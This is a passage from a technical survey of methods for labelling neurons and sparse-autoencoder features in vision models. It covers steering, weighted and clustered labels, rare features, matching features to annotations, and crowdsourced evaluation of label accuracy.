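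| Needs a bird and a branch | active | inactive | inactive |
| Is active around a bird | active beside the bird | inactive | active beside the bird |

In the first column, the feature could be active on the branch in every row, though in the second only if attention has moved the information. Each row has a different combination of entries in the other two columns, except the second and fourth, which differ only in where the feature is active.

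### Does steering reveal what activates a feature?

Steering labels a feature by adding its direction to the encoder's vectors and recording what a language model writes in response. The resulting label may not describe the images that activate the feature, because the direction does not determine when the feature is active. Labels taken from a feature's nearest word in CLIP's space have the same problem. Steering a white image by adding one direction at every position also gives the vision-language model an input unlike anything it saw in training.

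In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of how wide the gap is. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a CLIP encoder and used CLIP-Dissect to label each feature from its activations. Then they steered a white image with each feature, asked the vision-language model LLaVA to name in one word what the image showed, and measured how similar that word was to the label. They called a feature interpretable if its CLIP-Dissect score was above average, and steerable if the similarity was above average.

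Only 18.84% of the features were both interpretable and steerable. Another 19.87% were interpretable but not steerable, 25.03% were steerable but not interpretable, and 36.26% were neither. Among the interpretable features, 49% were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. The difference should have been much larger if a high CLIP-Dissect score meant a correct label and steering revealed what activates a feature. However, the cut-offs are only averages, and CLIP-Dissect's score is not a reliable measure of whether a label is correct. Some of the disagreement must be due to bad labels.

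In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) left out the language model and recorded how steering a feature changed CLIP's match between an image and each word in a vocabulary. They called a feature steerable if their measure exceeded 0.10, roughly its value when steering moves all the probability onto ten words. Of 12,000 features in one layer, 1,322 (11%) passed. Steering the others had little effect, or an effect spread over many words, in some cases thousands. The researchers suggest that these features may not matter for CLIP's output, may only work together with others, or may stand for something that the vocabulary has no word for. In each case, a feature could respond to something definite in images even if steering it produced nothing that a label could describe.

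The same split appears in language models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score for how well its activations fit a set of words, and an output score for how well its effect on the generated text fits them. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, but a high input score was little help.

The objection is sound, but steering labels still have some use. When Ferrando and colleagues scored labels on activations, steering labels had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.44 for labels from random directions. A feature's direction evidently carries some information about what activates the feature, though less than the top images do.

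Steering is probably most useful as a check on labels made from top images. When Ferrando and colleagues kept only the features whose steering label and top-image label had similar meanings, the top-image labels had a higher AUROC and a higher activation on generated images. The two methods go wrong for different reasons. A top-image label can name a bird that happens to appear with the feature, while a steering label depends on how a language model reacts to an odd input, a white image. For finding contextual bias, it seems better to keep the two labels separate than to merge them. The combined method scores well, but with heatmaps it still described an animal for 116 of the background features, compared with 125 without steering. Separate labels, such as "bird perched on a branch" and "intertwining branches", would at least alert a reader to the problem. Steering only works for encoders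 connected to a language model, which excludes DINOv2 on its own.

Gu and colleagues avoid the language model by turning the steered vectors back into a picture. They multiply a feature's activation by a factor γ at the patches where it is strongest, which changes each of those vectors to

h_p + (γ − 1) f_k(p) d_k

where f_k(p) is the feature's activation at patch p. A decoder trained to rebuild images from the encoder's vectors then draws the result, once with the feature reduced and once with it increased. This helps when two properties occupy the same patches, such as the colour and the texture of a wing, which no mask can separate. For one feature, the top images suggested pale tail feathers, but the tail's position or the bird being in flight would have fitted as well. Increasing the feature turned the tail white and left its position alone.

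Adding such pictures to examples with high and low activation raised the share of correctly judged pairs by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight settings. Text labels improved by a similar amount on a smaller set of bird features, from 62.9% to 64.7%. These gains may be small because about a third of the edited pictures did not show the intended change in a form that the feature responds to. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited pictures through the encoder again, the feature's activation had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Some of the failures must come from the image decoder, which doesn't draw every change correctly.

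## Features that respond to several things, weakly or rarely

A feature may respond to something different in images that activate it less strongly. A labeller that sees only the 5 or 20 images with the strongest activations cannot detect this, even if it sees those images perfectly.

### How much the strongest images account for

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on a network's output comes from its strongest images. They set the neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 validation images. (The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.) If I_k(x) is the combined change that neuron k causes on image x, the share due to its strongest images is

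top impact = Σ |I_k(x)| over the strongest images / Σ |I_k(x)| over all images

The table shows the average for all neurons, and for those in the first and last parts of the network.

| Strongest images included | Share of all images | All neurons | First layer | Last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
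| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

MILAN labels a neuron from its top 15 images, which account for 0.26% of the neuron's effect, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which account for 1.5%. Each of the top 15 images accounts for about nine times as much of the effect as an average image, but there are very few of them.

The figures don't carry over directly to SAE features. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on images where it is already zero, so all of its effect comes from the images that activate it. If only 50 images activate it, the top 20 are a large part of the evidence. The result for neurons is a better guide to features that are active on several per cent of all images, like those in the SAE that Karmacharya and colleagues used.

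Labels based only on the images that activate a neuron most strongly can omit what it responds to at lower activations. Neuron 136 in one layer of ResNet-50 responded to snow and skiing when it was highly active, and to dogs and similar animals at lower levels. Labelling methods that used only the top images described the snow but not the dogs. Ignoring the weaker images would do little harm for another neuron in the same layer, which responded to birds at all levels, though to different kinds at different strengths.

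### Labels with weights

Oikarinen and Weng propose labels that list several concepts, each with a weight. The label predicts the activation on image x as

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image. An invented label for a neuron like number 136 could be "2.0 × snow + 0.8 × dog". A ski slope, with probabilities of 0.95 for snow and 0.02 for a dog, gets a prediction of 1.92. A dog on a lawn (0.01 and 0.98) gets 0.80, and a husky in the snow (0.90 and 0.95) gets 2.56. The husky shows an assumption built into the formula, that two triggers in one image add up.

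The probabilities come from a data set's annotations or from SigLIP. The method fits the weights to the neuron's activations on every image in the training portion of the probing set, so the label has to account for weak activations too. It adds one concept at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another concept would raise the correlation on separate images by less than 0.02.

The researchers scored the labels by using a second, larger SigLIP model to estimate the probabilities on images not used in the fitting (10,000 for ImageNet), then correlating the predictions with the real activations. The table gives the average scores for neurons in the second-to-last layer of five networks, with CLIP-Dissect for comparison.

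| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted label, annotations | Weighted label, SigLIP | Concepts per SigLIP label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

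Length does not seem to be the only reason the weighted labels do better. For the two vision transformers, the weighted labels contain fewer than two concepts on average, yet the correlation is two to four times that of CLIP-Dissect. Much of the gain there must come from choosing the concept to fit all images instead of the top 100, or from using SigLIP instead of CLIP.

The weighted labels scored higher partly because the scorer and the labeller were both SigLIP models. With a CLIP model as the scorer, their correlation for the ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's, which fell from 0.19 to 0.17.

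Even so, a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations. The ablation score, which measures how well the predictions can replace the neuron while the network runs, was 0.07 for the weighted labels and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect, where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and Weng think that much of the shortfall comes from neurons that have no simple description. They suggest applying the method to SAE features, which may be easier to describe, but did not try it.

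### A label for each range of activation

Another approach gives a neuron separate labels for strong and weak activations. It builds on compositional explanations, a 2020 extension of *Network Dissection* that labels a neuron with a logical formula such as "cat OR dog" and, like its predecessor, considers only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm. For each range they search for the formula of up to three concepts whose annotated regions best overlap with the regions where the activation falls in that range:

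IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ S(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ S(x)|

M(x) is the part of image x where the activation lies in the range, and S(x) is the part where the formula is true. Both sums run over the whole probing set.

Computing this overlap for every candidate formula would make five searches per neuron far too slow. The researchers instead use the sizes and positions of the annotated regions to calculate an upper limit on each formula's overlap, and skip formulas whose limit is too low for them to be the best. In a test on the top range, this cut the number of formulas to evaluate from about 39,700 per neuron to 129, and the time from more than an hour to less than two minutes. The search finds the best formula among those it reaches, which may not be the best overall. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this limitation.

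In the last layer of a ResNet-18, many labels for weak activations were combinations of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The same few combinations came up repeatedly across neurons, and also in networks that had never been trained, which is a reason to be cautious about scores. La Rosa and colleagues call such activations unspecialised.

| Range of activation | Average IoU | Unspecialised |
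| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least meaningful labels have the highest IoU. Weak activations cover large parts of most images, and so do black, blue and grey, so they overlap a lot by chance. A label with an IoU of 0.27 for one activation range therefore isn't necessarily better than a label with an IoU of 0.09 for another.

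Weak activations of this kind also make recall harder to measure. If every activation above zero counts, a good label will seem to miss many images on which the neuron responds to nothing in particular. Excluding all weak activations would not solve this, because it would also exclude neuron 136's weak responses to dogs. Comparing the labels with those from an untrained network seems a better test, since a label that appears in both is not evidence of something the network has learned.

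In the stronger ranges, the labels often became more specific as the activation rose. One neuron, for example, responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. For other neurons, the labels changed subject completely, and one neuron's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. Weaker activations also tended to lie around the object that the strongest ones covered, which is another way a label can pick up context.

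La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range. The earlier study, which looked only at the top activations, found 31%. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Part of the increase also comes from the stricter rule, because a neuron with five labels has more chances to include an unrelated one. An increase is still plausible, given how neuron 136 behaves.

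A label with fifteen concepts is hard to read, particularly when ANDs, ORs and NOTs connect them. Oikarinen and Weng raise this objection in favour of their shorter weighted labels. But a reader can't tell from a weighted label such as "2.0 × snow + 0.8 × dog" whether the neuron responds to dogs or only to some kinds of pictures that often include them.

### When one label hides a second trigger

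Suppose a feature is active on 200 images, 120 of lighthouses and 80 of teapots. If every lighthouse activates it more strongly than any teapot, the 20 strongest images contain no teapots, and even an excellent labeller that sees only those images will write "lighthouse". The label may have a precision of 1, so testing it on photographs of lighthouses, whether found or generated, will seem to confirm it, but its recall is 0.6 because it misses the 80 teapot images.

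If lighthouses and teapots activate the feature equally, teapots are very likely to appear in the sample. When teapots make up 40% of the 200 images, the chance that 20 drawn at random include none is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. When they make up only 5%, the chance is about 36%. So the triggers that never appear among the top images are mostly weak or uncommon ones. Even if a teapot does appear, the label can omit it if the prompt is limited to what most of the images share.

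Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, developed a method that gives every feature several labels. They tested it only on language models. PRISM works in three steps:

1. It samples 1,000 texts at evenly spaced levels between the 99th and 100th percentile of the feature's activation, instead of taking the 1,000 strongest.
2. A text encoder turns these texts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into five groups.
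3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, receives the 20 strongest texts of each group and writes a label for that group.

PRISM gives each feature five labels, and the average similarity between them indicates how polysemantic the feature is. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, with a label about quantities. PRISM's labels for it also included personal experiences and indefinite articles.

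The researchers scored the labels with CoSy, which they adapted to text. The table shows the average AUC, with texts generated from each label as the positives.

| Features | Best of five labels | Average of five | Single label from another method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
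| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column reports the best of five labels, which would beat a single label even if all the labels were guesses. As a control, the researchers gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels written for other neurons. The best of these averaged 0.65, about the same as the single-label method's real labels. PRISM's best label averaged 0.85, well above the control, so at least one of its labels usually describes something that activates the neuron. The average of 0.65 across all of PRISM's labels suggests that many of the others do not. Neither column measures whether five labels together cover more of the neuron's activations than one does, which is the reason for having five.

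The results for SAE features were poor. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues take this as a sign that these features are less interpretable than neurons. The sampling could also be partly responsible. If a feature is active on 0.1% of texts, then 900 of the 1,000 levels between the 99th and 100th percentile lie below the point where it becomes active, so most of the texts that PRISM clusters are unrelated to it.

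The same steps would work on images, with CLIP vectors in place of text vectors and a sampling range that fits each feature's frequency. The nearest results for vision models come from methods that combine several concepts in other ways. For example, merging LINE's three best labels for a neuron raised the correlation with its activations by about half. Weighted labels can also reveal a second trigger. For one neuron in a vision transformer, Oikarinen and Weng obtained a label that covered bald eagles as well as military ships and aircraft. Because the label includes both, a reader can consider whether they are two separate triggers or one American theme.

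### Similar images and correct labels

Labelling would be easier if one could first pick out the features with a single trigger. The Monosemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025, attempts this by measuring how alike a feature's activating images are. In the version that Chiaburu and colleagues implemented, the score of feature k is

MS_k = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ a_i a_j cos(e_i, e_j), summed over all pairs of different images i and j

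Here n is the number of images, a_i is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled from 0 to 1, and e_i is the vector that a second encoder produces for image i. Using a second encoder avoids evaluating the studied model's features with the model itself. Pairs of images get more weight when both activate the feature strongly.

According to Chiaburu and colleagues, Pach and colleagues validated the score in an experiment with people. If the score agrees with people about whether a set of images belongs together, it is a useful measure of coherence. It cannot show that a label is right, because its formula does not include the label. Twenty photographs of birds on branches are very similar, so they score high whether the feature is labelled "bird", "branch" or "submarine". A correct label can also go with a low score. Zebras, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings look quite different, but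 "stripes" describes them all.

The formula has another property that matters for SAEs. It divides by the number of all pairs of images, not by the total weight of the pairs that count. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 50 of 50,000 images and 0 on the rest, and the 50 images are identical. No feature could be more coherent, yet its score is

(50 × 49) / (50,000 × 49,999) ≈ 0.000001

A feature that was fully active on every image would instead get the average similarity of the whole collection, which is much higher. Chiaburu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In all nine of their combinations of encoder and image collection, the ReLU SAE (half of its features active on each patch) had the highest average score, followed by the top-k SAE (20% active). The matching-pursuit SAE (0.8% active) came last, even though its features had the highest simulation scores in most of the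 nine. DINOv2's neurons, which are nearly always active, also scored higher than SAE features at all four layers tested. Dividing by the sum of the weights a_i a_j would remove this effect and give the 50 identical images a score of 1.

Klotz and colleagues found that the score barely distinguishes trained SAEs from untrained ones, but they too averaged it over whole SAEs. It may work better for ranking single features, though only among features with similar activation frequencies.

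### Splitting and absorption

Labels can be too broad even when each SAE feature has a single, clear trigger. One cause is feature splitting, in which several features share what people would regard as one concept. Suppose 900 images show dogs, and an SAE has one feature for hounds, one for terriers and one for all other dogs, each active on 300 of the images. The label "dog" fits every image that activates any of the three features. A labeller that sees nine terriers could easily choose it, and for the terrier feature it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.33 (300 of 900).

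Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature stays inactive on some cases because a more specialised feature covers them, as with the earlier dog feature that doesn't respond to poodles. If 50 of the 900 dogs are poodles, the label "dog" has a precision of 0.94, which most people would accept. But someone who uses the feature to find dogs, or switches it off to remove them, will miss every poodle. The top images don't show the problem because poodles are never among them. Finding it requires looking at images that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and noticing what they have in common.

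Klotz and colleagues also list composition, in which concepts that often appear together merge into one feature. This too can make a sensible label too broad. If a feature activates only when an image contains both a bird and a branch, the correct label names both, because "bird" or "branch" alone also describes many images that don't activate it.

When a concept is split across several features, it can be compared with a group of features instead of a single one. Klotz and colleagues do this with photographs in which people have annotated objects or attributes. They pick the feature that best matches a concept, set aside the images it covers, and look for another feature that matches the remaining images. The group counts as active when any of its features is active. In the main experiments, a group has at most three features, and the search stops early if adding another would not improve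 the F1 score.

In an invented example, a concept is true of 100 images. Feature A is active on 50 of them and on nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Feature B is active on 40 of the other 50 and on 10 unrelated images. Together they cover 90 of the 100 images, and F1 rises to 0.9. In the real data, groups of features consistently matched the annotations better than single features did, for all four kinds of SAE tested.

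This way of combining features works well when an SAE has divided dogs by breed. It works less well in another case from the paper, where the concept "striped belly" splits into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly region. A group that is active whenever either feature is active would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. Recovering "striped belly" would require both features to be active in the same place.

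These results mean that "dog" can be a good label for a group of features even if it is a poor label for each one. Software that labels one feature at a time cannot detect this. A simple safeguard would be to check whether other features in the same SAE have the same label. If they do, the labeller could compare the images that most strongly activate each feature and describe what sets each apart.

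### Rare features

SAE features are often active on a tiny fraction of images, and this limits what any method can learn about them. If a feature is active on 0.1% of images, the chance that 1,000 random images contain no example is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

If a feature activates on one in 1,000 images, it would appear dead in more than a third of random samples of 1,000 images. Finding at least 5 activating images with 95% probability takes about 9,200 random images, and finding at least 20 takes about 28,000. For a feature ten times rarer, both numbers are ten times higher.

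A few activating images also give only a rough estimate of a label's recall, the share of the feature's activating images that the label is true of. If five activating images are drawn at random and the label is true of all five, the usual 95% confidence interval for recall is 48% to 100%, because a label with 48% recall would pass all five checks about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ = 0.025). The more general bound from Yan and colleagues would put the lower limit at 39%. Raising the lower limit to 90% with the exact calculation takes 35 matches out of 35. If the feature activates on about one image in 1,000, finding 35 activating images means searching through about 35,000 random ones.

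The calculation applies only when the test images are drawn at random. Five matches among the five strongest images put no lower limit on the recall, since the rest of the activating images could show something else, as with neuron 136. Drawing the test images at random from all those with activation above zero would take no more work than picking the strongest ones.

Software that retrieves a feature's 20 strongest images always returns 20, even when fewer activate the feature. A feature active on one image in 10,000 should have about 5 activating images in a probing set of 50,000, so the other 15 or so in its top 20 will have an activation of zero. In the SAE with 30,000 features that Dreyer and colleagues studied, 42% of the features were active on fewer than 20 images. The most extreme case in this literature is the last block of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer. A labeller would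 have named every neuron in that block, but Oikarinen and Weng found that all of them were dead and that deleting the entire block did not affect the network's accuracy.

Chiaburu and colleagues' simulation test expressed activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 as the feature's maximum, so activations close to zero could be recorded as 0. Half of the ten scored images came from the feature's own top ten. For the matching-pursuit SAE on SigLIP and bird photographs, both the real and predicted values were zero in every cell of all ten images for 36 of the 200 features. These features must have had one or a few very strong activations and only weak ones on the rest of their top images. A correlation cannot be calculated when every value is zero, so these features do not count towards the average score.

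The practical remedy is to count an image as an example only if it activates the feature to at least a set fraction of the feature's own maximum. Features with too few examples would then stay unlabelled, and a paper could report the number of these features.

### Features that never reach the results

Many studies exclude rare features before measuring label quality, so the reported averages describe the more common ones. Chiaburu and colleagues count 16 cells per image and require a feature to be active in more than 320 cells across all images. The number of images a feature needs depends on how much of each image it covers. A feature that fills the whole picture passes with 21 images, or 0.4% of the 5,794 bird photographs, while one that responds to a bird's eye and is active in one cell per image needs 321, or 5.5%. The researchers then keep the 200 features with the highest average activation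 over all images. To reach the same average as a feature active on 10% of images, one active on 0.1% has to be 100 times as strong when active.

Wesp and colleagues labelled the 100 most monosemantic features of each of their SAEs. When choosing wrong answers for their ranking test, they excluded descriptions of features that had 10 or fewer activations or were always active. That was sensible, because nonsensical descriptions would have made the test too easy. But rare features make up a large part of these SAEs, which have four levels, from coarse to detailed. The median DINOv3 feature was active on about 17,000 images in the coarsest level and 152 in the most detailed. The most detailed level also contains 2,361 of the 3,577 features for which the images that activate them most strongly shared more organs than random images do, so the features that look most specific are often the ones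 with the fewest examples.

In this data set, 152 images may also be less evidence than they seem. The 909,873 images are slices from 1,844 scans, an average of about 490 per scan, and neighbouring slices look very similar. A feature could be active on 152 slices of a single patient. Its ten strongest images would then show almost the same organs, so it would get a high monosemanticity score, although it might be responding to something peculiar to that scan. Before labelling, the researchers choose the five least similar of the top 20 images, but this cannot help if all 20 come from one patient. It would help to count patients instead of slices.

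In Gu and colleagues' prediction test, labels for rare features did better than guessing but left many pairs undecided. This result may be a better guide to the typical SAE feature than results from the most active or most coherent 1%.

### Other images, other labels

A label also depends on which images are in the probing set. If a feature responds to yellow vehicles, a set with many school buses and no taxis would lead to the label "school bus", while photographs of New York streets would lead to "taxi". Both labels fit the images used but are too narrow. The effect can be large even when the correct name is among the candidate labels. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on output neurons roughly halved when small photographs of other subjects replaced ImageNet pictures.

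Methods that use annotated concepts have the same problem with both the images and the words, since the data set supplies both. La Rosa and colleagues, who cite Ramaswamy and colleagues on this point, found that their general results held for other data sets, including the finding that labels for weak activations are uninformative. But their method does not ensure that a neuron keeps the same label across data sets.

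Small changes to the pixels of a set of photographs can change a feature's label. Oikarinen and Weng cite two 2023 studies, by Srivastava and colleagues and by Nanfack and colleagues, as evidence that labels based only on the highest activations are not robust and are easy to manipulate. The pixel changes slightly alter the activations, so images just below the cut-off can replace images just above it. In the weathervane example, swapping one image out of 20 was enough to turn "rooster" into "steeple". If a labeller uses the top 20 images, someone who wants to mislead an auditor could replace all of its evidence with 20 altered pictures that have very high activations. Those pictures would make up only 0.04% of a probing set of 50,000.

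Oikarinen and Weng hope that labels fitted to the whole range of activations will be less vulnerable. Twenty altered pictures would carry little weight among thousands of ordinary ones for a neuron that is active on most images, but they would make up more than a quarter of the active examples for a feature that only 50 ordinary images activate.

Yan and colleagues' guarantees assume that the probing set is a random sample, and they cover only the error from having too few images. A larger sample of ImageNet photographs makes the estimate for ImageNet photographs more precise, but it does not make a label safer to use on X-rays or street scenes. The guarantees also no longer hold if someone has chosen or altered the images with the label in mind.

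## Checking features and labels against human judgment

Researchers who want people to check labels usually hire raters on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The raters see a label next to the ten or so images that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the label fits. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this measures only recall, here the share of the top images that the label fits, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. A label can also get a perfect score without fitting any of the images that activate the neuron more weakly. More careful raters would not fix either problem, because they would still see only the top images.

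### Choosing which images people rate

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) use crowd ratings to estimate correlation, a metric that passes the sanity tests. They later repeated the study on a larger scale in *Beyond Top Activations*.

Computing the correlation requires knowing whether the label is true of each image in the probing set. At $0.004 per rating, collecting three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost $600 per label. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless for rare content. If a label is true of 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

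The researchers instead draw image x with probability

q(x) = 0.8 × |a(x) c(x)| / Σ |a c| + 0.2 / N

Here N is the number of images, a(x) is the neuron's activation and c(x) is SigLIP's estimate of whether the label is true. Both a(x) and c(x) are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The sample then contains many images that strongly activate the neuron and seem to fit the label. To correct for this, the calculation multiplies each image's contribution by (1/N) / q(x), so an image that was 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts one-fiftieth as much. Top-and-random sampling normally lacks this correction.

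The method helps more when SigLIP recognises the content well. The researchers simulated samples of 180 images for the 2,048 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50. For the 1,059 neurons whose labels SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the average error was 9% of the true correlation with the method's samples and 68% with random samples. For the 217 neurons whose labels SigLIP could barely recognise, the average error was 27% with both kinds of sample.

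These tests used neurons, but the formula should also work for rare SAE features. In the earlier example, a feature was active on 50 of 50,000 images, and its broad label was also true of 950 inactive ones. If SigLIP made no mistakes, about 3 of the 180 sampled images would come from those 950, and the chance of sampling none of them would be about 4%. With 25 top images and 25 random ones, that chance was 62%.

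### Correcting for raters' mistakes

To measure how often raters are wrong, the researchers used ten neurons labelled with ImageNet class names, so that the correct answers were known. Nine people rated each of 600 images per neuron, and about 23% of their ratings were wrong, compared with 13% in an earlier test with five neurons. Errors this frequent would make a naive study of rare content unreliable. If one person rated all 50,000 images for a label that is true of 50, they would mark about 38 of those 50 as matching, along with about 11,500 images that don't match.

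*Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings. If y raters say that the label is true of an image and n say that it is not, the probability that it is true is

P = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B), where A = 0.77^y × 0.23^n and B = 0.23^y × 0.77^n

and p is the probability before anyone has rated the image. With p = 0.05, two votes for and one against give a probability of only 0.15, while three votes for give 0.66. A majority vote would treat both images as certain matches.

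The researchers tried setting p to 0.05 for every image and setting it to SigLIP's estimate. SigLIP's estimate gave smaller errors in their tests, but using it makes the result partly a SigLIP score. If SigLIP's estimate is 0.1% and all three raters disagree with it, the combined probability is still under 4%.

Better sampling and better use of the ratings together cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The final study used 180 images per label and three raters per image, which comes to $2.16 per label.

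### Which labels did best

The study covered 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, each with labels from five methods. One method was Oikarinen and Weng's weighted labels, limited to a single concept chosen with SigLIP. The table shows the average correlations. "Ratings only" means p was 0.05 for every image, although SigLIP still helped choose the images.

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | Transformer, ratings only | Transformer, with SigLIP |
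| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted label, one concept | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The weighted-label method comes first in every column. It also came first in the smaller 2025 study, with an average of 0.195, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.160 and the other three at about 0.12. The researchers think this is because it fits its labels to the whole range of activations, while most of the other methods focus on the highest ones.

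The method's lead over CLIP-Dissect is less secure when SigLIP's estimates are excluded. On the transformer, its score is 56% higher than CLIP-Dissect's with the estimates included but only 9% higher with ratings alone, and neither of the two ratings-only differences is statistically significant. Including the estimates probably favors the method because it also uses SigLIP to choose labels. Its lead over the other three methods is significant in all four columns.

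Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, the two methods that use language models to write labels, did no better than the simpler methods. MAIA would need about 255 hours to label the whole ResNet-50 layer, compared with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. According to the researchers, both methods often write labels that are too specific, and the quality of their labels varies more. MAIA wrote one of the best labels in the published examples, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but it also returned "Undetermined Selectivity". The two methods used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models, so newer models might do better.

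Even the best averages are low. Raters' remaining mistakes pull the correlations down, and the expected error for a single label is 20% to 25% of its score, so the absolute values are rough. Several neurons in the transformer did have good labels, with scores above 0.5. One of them seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats. No ResNet-50 neuron had a very high score, and one responded to both trains and invertebrates.

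### How much people agree

Agreement between raters was poor. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the transformer labels. On the ten test neurons, kappa was 0.77 among three of the researchers and 0.40 among the crowd raters.

Haste probably explains part of the difference. A task with 15 images paid five cents and took about 15 seconds, or one second per image. The instructions suggested looking up unfamiliar terms such as "ground beetle", which nobody can do in that time. But some of the disagreement comes from labels such as "Undetermined Selectivity", because there is no right answer to whether a photograph shows that.

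Careful raters are expensive, and on the test neurons, SigLIP's estimates alone were about as accurate as those from 800 crowd ratings per label without SigLIP. The researchers recommend using only SigLIP for budgets below 100 ratings per label, combining it with human ratings for budgets up to 1,000, and using only human ratings above that. These thresholds were based on ImageNet class names, which SigLIP recognizes well. For a label like "thin grey lines across the picture", human ratings may be worth paying for at much smaller budgets.

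The study gives no error rates for SAE features. The researchers suspect that language-model labels would do better on these features than on neurons, because the top images may describe an SAE feature more completely than they describe a neuron.

### Matching features to annotations

Klotz and colleagues use existing human annotations instead of hiring raters. One of their data sets, CUB, contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. The other, COCO, contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of objects.

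They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. Besides the top-k and Matryoshka SAEs discussed earlier, they used BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per image across a batch, so some images can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

As described earlier, the method matches each attribute with a group of up to three features, chosen one at a time. At each step it picks the feature with the highest

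F0.5 = 1.25 T / (1.25 T + 0.25 M + W)

where T is the number of images with the attribute that activate the feature, M the number with the attribute that don't, and W the number without the attribute that do. An activation on a wrong image costs four times as much as a missed one. This makes sense for a group, since another feature can cover the missed images but can't cancel a wrong activation.

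Suppose that images 1 to 6 out of 10 show a striped breast, and that an SAE has three features.

| Feature | Active on images | F1 | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1–5 and 7–9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| B | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 4–6 and 10 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

B has the highest F0.5, so it is chosen first. C best matches the three images that B misses, so it comes next. The pair is active on images 1 to 6 and 10, for an F1 of 0.92. Adding A would lower the F1 to 0.75, so the search stops. Selecting by F1 instead would have led to A first and then C, a pair that is active on all ten images and has an F1 of 0.75.

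Choosing the features with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to cover the same images. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on COCO, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.16, while groups built step by step scored 0.40. Both figures are averages over all objects, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE.

### Untrained and random controls

That subtraction is necessary because an SAE with random weights also matches some annotations by chance. Its score rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, on both data sets and with both encoders. Raw matching scores alone could therefore make larger SAEs seem more interpretable when they just have more chances to match an annotation by luck.

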